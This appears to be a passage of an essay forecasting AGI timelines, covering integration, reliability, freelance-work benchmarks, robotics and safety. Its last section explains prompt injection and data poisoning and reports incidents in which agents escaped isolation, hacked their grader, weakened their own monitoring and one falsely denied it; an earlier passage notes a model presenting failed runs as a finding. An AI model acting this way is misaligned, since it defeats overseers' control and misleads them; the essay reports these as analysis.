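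Karpathy thinks the present method needs several more ideas, and a decade is comfortably enough time for four to six major changes. AGI could arrive sooner than he estimates if notes and long contexts make some of those changes unnecessary, or if AI helps researchers find them faster. It could take longer if solving each problem reveals another, as happened with the agents he tried to build at OpenAI before language models existed.

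How much AI can help depends on what kind of problem is left. Continual learning looks fairly suitable for automated research because a lab can measure whether a model has learned a new skill and kept its old ones. Good judgement in open-ended work is less suitable because people don't agree on how to score it. If good judgement is the last thing missing, somebody will first have to ask the right question, and Ord found the least evidence for that skill.

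## How long does it take to put capable AI to work?

After his interview, Karpathy posted a list of remaining work that included integration. Integration means connecting a model to an organisation's data, software, permissions, checks and habits, then reorganising the work around it.

Suppose an insurance company wants AI to settle claims for water damage. The model has to read policies in one database and photographs in another. It needs a login that lets it pay customers up to some limit. Managers have to decide which claims a person will check, and how to explain a refusal to the regulator. Because current models don't learn on the job, somebody also has to write down what the staff know but nobody has recorded, such as which local builder always quotes too much. Even then, the company will gain little if an assessor still reads every file.

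Many companies have got stuck at this stage. In a 2025 MIT study that sceptics often cite, 95% of company trials of custom-built AI tools brought little or no return. As Understanding AI explains, that figure doesn't cover general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, whose trials led to successful use 40% of the time. The researchers attributed the trouble with custom tools to complicated integration and a poor fit with how people already worked.

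### The march of nines

Karpathy expects it to take years to put AI to work, partly because reliability improves slowly. He spent five years on self-driving at Tesla, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress there was "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine. The second is 99% and the third is 99.9%, and in his experience each takes about as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines while he was there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

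The nines matter because most jobs have many steps. If mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the result, LeCun's formula for long answers applies to steps as well. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*:

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Almost never | Almost never |
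| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time looks excellent in a short demonstration, yet it fails nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks.

Each extra nine also lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same success rate, so adding nines at a steady rate is much the same as growing the time horizon exponentially. On METR's curve with steepness *b* = 1, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% on tasks of a fixed length takes about three and a half doublings of the horizon. That is about two years at the old pace of seven months per doubling, which agrees well with Karpathy's experience at Tesla, and about one year at the recent pace of 3.6 months. If *b* is 1/2, each nine takes twice as long.

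How many nines of reliability a job needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Patel told Karpathy that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that people usually think software can tolerate more mistakes. Karpathy disagreed about software that companies run, where one security hole can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He accepted that casual vibe coding doesn't need the same care. Plenty of office work doesn't either, since a colleague will read the draft before it goes out.

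### Mistakes that an agent can repair

As the Navier–Stokes proof showed, agents can repair many of their mistakes, so the 37% in the table is often too pessimistic. If a good check lets an agent catch and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

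Mistakes can also come in clusters. An agent that misreads its instructions may get half the steps in one task wrong, then do the next 49 tasks perfectly. It gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 98% of its tasks. But clustering makes some checks less useful, because a second copy of the same model may misread the instructions in the same way.

An agent can't fix a mistake it doesn't recognise. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to give its own work to AI. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, a conclusion that would have been wrong even if every later step had been done perfectly.

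### Self-driving since 1986

Karpathy says that much of his intuition about timelines comes from self-driving cars, where many mistakes are impossible to repair. He dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s, and Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, then Google's self-driving project, took him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought a product was very close.

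Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, six years after that ride. By the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in a few American cities, and it has added cities since. A single accident set back its rival, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permit. A little over a year later, Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service.

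When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it still wasn't finished. He will consider it finished when it is so common that people don't need a driving licence. In October 2025 he thought Waymo still had few cars because they weren't economical, and he noted that staff in remote centres help cars that appear to have no driver. His view of Waymo is an informed guess, since he had led part of a competitor's programme but said he didn't know the details of Waymo's operation.

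Patel doubted that other jobs would take as long, because engineers had to give self-driving cars reliable perception and some common sense, whereas language models already have much of both. Moving AI into a new occupation might then be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Running another copy of a model is also cheaper than buying another car for a taxi fleet. Karpathy wasn't convinced that models already had so much of what they needed. He also pointed out that driving is only one of the thousands of things people do, and that software engineering can go wrong in more ways.

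Patel's comparison seems to fit work that somebody reviews before it takes effect, including a lot of office work, while Karpathy's seems to fit work where the AI's mistakes reach the customer directly. For example, the insurer could let AI draft settlement letters long before letting it send the money.

### Freelance projects, from 2.5% to 41.3%

The most direct evidence on whole jobs comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, a website where businesses hire them. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each includes a brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished version. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project (median 11.5), and the average price was about $633.

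An agent receives the brief and the files and hands in its own version. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept that version as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The team keeps 230 of the projects private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5%. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The largest jump came when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 two months earlier, as Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this result alone established that the model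 could do important tasks that had been impossible before.

Some of the increase up to the summer probably came from a better setup for the agents. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent as a critic, because the agents doing the work accepted their own output too readily. The critic opened the files, reviewed them as a demanding client would, and sent them back for revision.

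The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so at a 15.8% success rate, an acceptable result could cost as much as $950, more than the average professional charged. At a 41.3% success rate, the same budget would put the cost at $363 at most. Either way, someone still has to work out which results are acceptable. The Center built an AI judge to do this, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when human judges had passed 6.25%.

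The agents failed mainly because they lacked particular skills, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving video game, and they failed even when the work was quick for a person. Their success rate did not fall as projects got longer, whereas it would have fallen sharply if small, independent mistakes were the main problem. That may be why the score could more than double in two months, since a model that gains a missing skill can suddenly do a whole class of projects.

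Karpathy's nines can also be applied to this index. The odds of success (passes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, each nine would take about nine months, and the best agent would pass 90% of projects around September 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from two scores, and it can't be extended much past 90% because the judges agree only a little more than 94% of the time.

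### What the index leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues had to leave most of integration out of their test. They excluded projects in which the freelancer had to talk to the client or wait to see whether the work had succeeded. They also made sure each brief contained enough information to do the job, which instructions in an office rarely do.

Epoch's tasks are closer to ordinary employment, because the models have to gather context and use the same tools as Epoch's staff. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and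 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newer models didn't meet the employee standard either.

A model that meets 65% of the standards may save its user some time, but someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. The larger saving comes when the model is good enough that people can stop checking its work closely. Epoch has reached that point with one task, making basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try. It has partly automated the task and dropped it from the test. If other jobs work the same way, companies will see small benefits from AI for a long time, then large ones once it passes the standard for many tasks together.

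### AI as normal technology

AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, and Hong and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the benchmarks. Many contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on these benchmarks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect a gap even if the benchmarks were perfect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant.

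Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing a method, developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy as separate steps. Each takes time, and the last depends on how fast people, companies and laws change. A better model may arrive every few months, but a hospital can't retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes that often. People have good reason to move even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the number of people who have tried AI is a poor measure of how much they use it.

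Electric motors are the standard precedent. Understanding AI retells the economist Paul David's 1990 account. Motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a giant shaft that drove all the machines. The great advantage of electricity was that every workstation could have its own motor, so owners could arrange the building to suit the work. But that meant redesigning the factory, and architects and engineers needed years of trial and error to learn how.

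Computers followed a similar course. Intel released its first general-purpose microchips in the early 1970s, and the American productivity boom that many people credit to computers ran from 1997 to 2004. If AI takes as long after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, its main economic effects would come in the late 2040s or later.

### Can AI do its own integration?

Unlike a motor, an AI might be able to redesign the factory around itself. Patel argued to Karpathy that nobody has to plan how a skilled, experienced immigrant will fit into the economy, because the immigrant finds a job or starts a company. He thought billions of capable AIs could do the same, and pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades when they had many able workers and a lot of catching up to do. Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming a sudden jump, and said he could find no precedent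 for one in the statistics.

Some engineering work from 2026 supports Patel. Old software is one of the main obstacles to integration, because a company may depend on programs that few people still understand and that can take years to replace. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible migrations, which move programs to a new language or system.

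Agents can also build new systems. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* that 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 built a laptop operating system in about eight days.

These are favourable cases, though. In a migration, the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do, and its tests reveal most mistakes. Nobody has a test for whether an insurer has reorganised its claims department correctly. Both examples also come from Anthropic, which sells the models and whose engineers know them unusually well. Vonk adds that a thousand agents produce a thousand times as much work to check, and that whoever gave the instructions remains responsible for that work.

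Customer spending is broader evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He trusts revenue more than any benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He explains that growth accelerated partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total.

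Revenue can grow this fast even if few new businesses start using AI, as long as existing customers buy much more each year. Adoption is probably fast in some places and slow in others. A software company already keeps its work on computers, with tests and a record of every change, so an agent can do much of the integration itself. In a hospital, an agent could write the software that connects two databases, but people would still have to give it access to patients' records and accept responsibility for what it did. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades looks plausible for the hospital but much too long for the software company. A new firm built around AI may also take customers from an old one before the old one finishes reorganising.

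### Does slow adoption delay AGI?

Most definitions of AGI describe an ability, so AGI can exist before many people use it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the tasks they involve. An AI could meet his definition this winter, long before most businesses reorganise their work around it.

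Slow adoption could still delay AGI indirectly. Labs need revenue, or investors who expect revenue, to pay for chips, so disappointing sales would slow research. Revenue is multiplying every year, so this isn't yet a serious constraint. Slow adoption could also hold back AI's ability to do jobs that people have never fully written down, because labs may need experience of those jobs and will get less of it from industries that are slow to adopt AI. This lack of experience would affect AI research much less, because the labs are among the heaviest users of their own models.

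An AI that fails one time in ten at work people do dependably isn't yet as good as they are, so reliability has to improve before AGI arrives, whereas a company can sort out permissions, liability and reorganisation afterwards. Going from 90% to 99.99% reliability would take five to seven and a half years at the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, which is half to three-quarters of his ten-year estimate. At the recent pace of the Remote Labor Index, it would take a little over two years.

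In his reply to the interview, Mowshowitz wrote that adding some years for AI to spread through the economy "also ends up in the same place" and only delays the result. The delay would help some people more than others. The claims assessor might keep the job for another ten years while the insurer reorganises, but a government worried about what an AI could do inside the lab that built it would get hardly any extra time.

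## How much does the physical world add to the wait?

Karpathy's list of remaining work also included the sensors and actuators, such as cameras and motors, that an AI needs to do physical work. People in the field call this embodiment. Some definitions of AGI exclude physical work, but "any economically valuable task" includes it, so an AI that could do every office job would still have to learn physical jobs such as rewiring a house.

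### Why robots have less to learn from

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody has kept a comparable record of movement. The internet has plenty of video, but a video of someone cracking an egg doesn't show how hard they squeezed, or which motor commands would make a robot do the same.

Robotics companies therefore make much of their own data, usually by having a person steer the robot through a task. The designer of one set of robot challenges explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a person does this hundreds of times per task, and a model then learns from the recordings. Some tasks need far more demonstrations. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that Google DeepMind used 2,000 to teach a robot an easy version of lacing shoes, and the robot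 succeeded 70% of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time.

Robots may need a sense of touch less than people expected. The designer of the challenges had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras and more demonstrations. However, they succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across his challenges.

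Testing a robot is slow too. To be 95% sure that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, its maker needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. If each attempt is a half-hour load of laundry, that takes 1,500 hours, or about two months of continuous work, and somebody has to reset the laundry each time. More robots would shorten the wait, but the maker has to buy and repair them. A failed attempt by a coding agent mostly wastes computing time, whereas a robot that falls over can damage itself or injure someone.

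Robots that work near people need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's models can detect a person entering the robot's working area and stop the robot, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this isn't a guaranteed safety-rated system. Amazon avoids the problem by keeping people out of the area where Vulcan, its warehouse picking arm, works.

### From a camera image to a motor command

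Many of the leading robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from images and text, so it already knows what a watering can looks like, and then train it to produce movements. At each step it receives the latest camera images *o* and an instruction *l*, and gives the next short run of movements *a*:

*a* = π(*o*, *l*)

Here π is the trained network, and *a* might be a list of target positions for the joints. The hand that DeepMind uses on the Apollo 2 humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person) can move in 22 independent ways, so the list is long. Ordinary control software drives the motors towards the targets, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

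In the simplest form of training on demonstrations, developers adjust π to make the average of

‖π(*o*, *l*) − *a*(human)‖²

as small as possible, where *a*(human) is what the person steering the robot did at that moment. The robot learns to copy. The weakness of copying is that a small slip can put the robot in a position that no demonstrator ever recorded, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong.

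Longer jobs also need a planner. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a separate reasoning model that plans the steps, passes each one to the VLA, and tries again if a step fails. In July the two models together could handle tasks lasting several minutes. Coding agents, by comparison, can finish tasks that take a person about a week.

Training data can also come from sources other than demonstrations. Skild AI trains its models in simulation on many robot bodies, and 1X starts with a model that generates video and derives the robot's actions from it. Simulated trials cost much less than real ones. When the Toyota Research Institute compared general robot models with single-task specialists, it ran 47,000 trials in simulation and 1,800 on real robots. The general models did at least as well on nearly every task. But simulation is more reliable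 for crossing a room than for handling objects, where contact forces matter and a small error in position can knock over a glass.

### 96% on the Mercedes lines

The best factory result of late 2026 comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 robots picked up loose metal brackets, sorted them and packed them into containers, succeeding 96% of the time (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). A reasoning model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

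The trial took place in real factories, which makes the result more impressive than a laboratory demonstration. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, the maker of Apollo 2, said in 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) that performance improved a lot after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly on the real line. But the trial was a proof of concept with one kind of part. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) also notes that Google didn't disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made, or how fast the line ran.

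The 96% success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 scores 96%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%. It also isn't clear what counted as a success. If 96% refers to single brackets, the robot would pack a kit of ten without a mistake only two times in three.

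Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the best warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Going from 96% to 99.9% adds 1.6 of what Karpathy calls nines, which would take roughly three to four years at the pace he remembers from Tesla.

The trial doesn't show how well the robots would do at other jobs. Google reports that success rates on more than 200 laboratory tasks rose by 30% to 100% over its earlier baseline, but how reliable the robots are now depends on where they started. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, July's model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in and 40% of attempts to seal a ziplock bag. Even if the new model has doubled that last figure, it still fails with one bag in five. Google DeepMind nevertheless claims "human-level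 dexterity" on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page.

### Language models at the controls

A company might not need a special robot model if a general one could do the job, but that depends on the software between the model and the motors. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. None could operate a humanoid without one, though newer models did better than older ones. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language models are also slow, because they have to think between commands and often have to send them over the internet. The delay is fine for choosing the next shelf but too long for catching a falling cup. For now, general models seem better suited to planning a robot's tasks than to controlling its movements.

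### What robots can do in a home

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review independently assesses how well robots do household work, though it relies largely on what companies had shown or reported. They graded six tasks and found that no robot was yet doing the whole of any task commercially.

| Task | Best evidence by February 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Validated in the lab |
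| Tidying a bedroom | One robot did every part, even in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try | Validated in the lab |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Robots loaded dishwashers and wiped counters, but none did the whole job | Significant limits |
| Watering plants | Robots did the basic task, but spilled water on leaves and floors | Significant limits |
| Taking out the trash | Robots carried bags, but none took one out of an indoor bin or closed it | Significant limits |
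| Cooking simple meals | Robots grilled meat and made a sandwich, but nobody showed one making pasta or a salad | Early research |

Some of these grades are probably out of date. In February no robot in the review had closed a trash bag, but by July Gemini Robotics 2 could tie one in 44% of attempts.

The review's main concern is transfer, or whether a robot can use a skill on new objects or in a new place. High reliability is worth much less without it. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection, but towels are nearly all alike. Homes change constantly, and few people would want to retrain a robot whenever they bought new pans. Physical Intelligence has shown the most transfer, with a robot that folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

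Rivière and Denain think speed matters less, because robots can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot that takes two and a half times as long as a person can do eight hours' worth of human work. But most of the robots in the review took about five times as long as a person to fold towels, and at that speed they would do only four hours' worth. Erdil, whose forecasts are among the more cautious, expects robots to do simple jobs like folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

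### How many robots can factories make?

One robot that could do any physical job would satisfy a definition of AGI based on ability. Replacing workers would take an enormous number of robots, and nobody knows exactly how many humanoids the industry makes now. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives a fourth. The counters may define "humanoid" differently. The manufacturer Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled robots from the total of about 18,000 it says it has built (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026).

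If output doubles every year, the number of years it takes to reach a million machines a year is

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ present yearly output)

The table takes twice the half-year count as the present yearly output.

| Source of the count | First half of 2026 | Yearly rate | Doublings needed | First year above a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 38,200 | 4.7 | 2031 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 44,000 | 4.5 | 2031 |
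| A Chinese industry alliance, China only | 30,000 | 60,000 | 4.1 | 2031 |
| The head of a Chinese industry body, China only | 40,000 | 80,000 | 3.6 | 2030 |

The twofold disagreement changes the date by only about a year, because output is assumed to double yearly. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 this summer. Doubling yearly from 50,000 also takes output past a million in 2031. Growth may be faster than that, since Counterpoint found that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year. At that pace, output would pass a million in 2028 or 2029.

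Making a million robots a year is conceivable, since the car industry makes that many vehicles in about four days. But the world has more than three billion workers. Even if there were buyers for every robot and output doubled every year, reaching a billion robots a year would take ten more years, until around 2040.

Demand may run out long before that. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reports that production already exceeds proven demand, and that the next question is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. A humanoid also isn't the best shape for most industrial jobs. Amazon has already deployed more than a million non-humanoid robots, most with little autonomy, so the current shortage is more of skill than of machines.

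### Does AGI need a body?

If AGI means doing all human work, robotics may well determine when it arrives. Even assembling one model car, as Barnett's Metaculus question requires, could delay it. The most similar task in the Epoch review is assembling IKEA furniture, which has much larger parts. Rivière and Denain put that task at the early research stage because the best robot could only position planks while a person did all the screwing.

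If AGI is defined by work done on a computer, as it is for LEAP's panel and for TED-AI, its date doesn't depend on robots. Such an AI could still have a lot of influence over the physical world by paying people to act for it, or by guiding a technician through a repair using a phone camera. AI research, the work most likely to speed everything else up, doesn't need robots either, because people can build and maintain the data centres. Other research depends more on physical work. For example, an AI that designs a drug in an afternoon still has to wait for somebody to test it.

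So in practice AGI could arrive without a body and change a great deal, while plumbers and nurses kept most of their work.

### Could capable AI hurry the robots along?

People who expect AI research to accelerate have a good reason to expect capable robots soon afterwards. If Kokotajlo is right that automated research will soon allow AI to learn from much less data, robots would benefit more than most systems, because somebody has to spend time on every demonstration they learn from. AI is already helping on a small scale. Google used Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, to generate simulated training data for its robots and to analyse their failures. One of Google's July models could adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

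Thinking is only part of the work of developing robots. Someone also has to build the factory, make the machine tools, and test whether a joint still works after a million bends. Suppose robots good enough for most physical jobs are ten years away at today's pace, with five years spent on design and software and five on physical trials and construction. If AI made the design and software work ten times faster but didn't speed up the rest, the wait would still be five and a half years.

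That division is a guess, and the physical half isn't fixed. Better simulation reduces the number of trials needed, and a company with enough money can run a thousand robots at once. Determined people can also build factories quickly. Ford started work on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, and by 1944 the plant was producing about one aircraft an hour. But that took three years, in wartime, for a product engineers already knew how to build. So the reply seems right that robotics would accelerate less than software, but it doesn't justify a delay of decades.

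The physical world adds most to the shortest timelines. If AI could do all computer work by the start of 2028, adding the example's five and a half years would put AGI in Karpathy's full sense in mid-2033, still a little before his date. LEAP's median expert expects AI to master office work only in 2050. That gives robots another 24 years of ordinary progress, and they may well be ready before AI masters office work.

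## How much time do safety and security add?

Karpathy's list of remaining work also included safety and security, with jailbreaks and poisoning as examples. Some of this work is needed before anyone would hire an AI as a worker, because an employer can't give the company's passwords to an AI that strangers can persuade to misuse them. Safety concerns can also delay AGI when a company or a government deliberately holds back an AI that might otherwise be ready.

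### Taking orders from strangers

In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material the AI reads while it works. A language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. For instance, the insurer's claims agent might open a builder's invoice that contains a hidden instruction to approve the full amount. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants text that a developer will collect for training, so that the finished model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears in its input.

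Poisoning a language model's training data can take little effort. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The trigger only made the model write gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a poisoned model could do.

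For jailbreaks and prompt injection, a success rate means little unless one knows how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt works with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If an AI resists 99% of attacks, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If it resists 99.9%, that chance falls below 10%, but an attacker who automates the attack and tries 1,000 times again has a 63% chance.

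How well an AI must resist attacks depends on what it can access. Suppose the insurer saves $20 on every claim its agent settles. If a successful attack costs $10,000, the agent saves more than it loses as long as attackers succeed on fewer than one claim in 500. If an attacker could make the agent transfer $1 million, the limit falls to one in 50,000. That hundredfold improvement is two of Karpathy's nines, which would take 40 to 60 months at the pace he remembers from Tesla, or about 18 months at the recent pace of the Remote Labor Index. Neither pace comes from security work, where attackers keep looking for new weaknesses, so these figures are only a rough guide.

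A company can avoid some of the wait by giving the agent less access, such as by capping payments or having a person approve every new bank account. But then the AI does only part of the job. That matters a good deal if AGI means an AI that employers would choose over a person, but hardly at all if it means an ability that a lab can demonstrate under controlled conditions.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

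The most serious failures of the year involved no outside attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards to see their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

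Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

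Nineteen cases could be a tiny share of all the work OpenAI's agents did. Outsiders can't calculate how often the agents misbehave without knowing the number of runs, and the count includes only misbehaviour that OpenAI noticed. The cases are better evidence of what kind of mistake remains than of how common it is. Several of these agents seem to have treated a boundary as just another obstacle to finishing the task.

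Better agents may make that problem worse. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Developers want persistence because an agent that gives up at the first difficulty can't do a week's work, but a very persistent agent is also more likely to look for a way round a restriction. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited about seven weeks at most for an improved model.

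### Twenty-five days without training

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also suspended research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let them resume one workload at a time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

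A second pause followed a month later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. When OpenAI resumed, it barred internet access for frontier training.

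The two pauses add up to about 25 days. OpenAI may have lost more time, since its largest run waited longer, or less, since other research continued. The pauses may not delay the first AGI at all, because a pause at one company moves that date only if the company would have got there first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said in August it didn't need to slow down.

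Monitoring uses computing power continuously. OpenAI's detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. To do the same work with monitoring, a lab therefore needs 1.2 times as much computing power, which is about 0.26 doublings (log₂ 1.2). That takes about seven weeks if its computing power doubles every six months, and about three months if it doubles every year. The delay doesn't grow as long as the overhead stays at 20%.

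### Altman and Brockman's limits

*Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might need something like a global surveillance regime. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender human control. They want labs to agree on limits to how much more capable than people AI may become, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

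They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which their chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. It depends on how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* places, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*, and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

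Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, and with it much of what makes models capable, because it is easy to game, and because a cap on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own work on Navier–Stokes supports the first point, since running many agents for a long time greatly increased what they could do without changing the model's pre-training loss.

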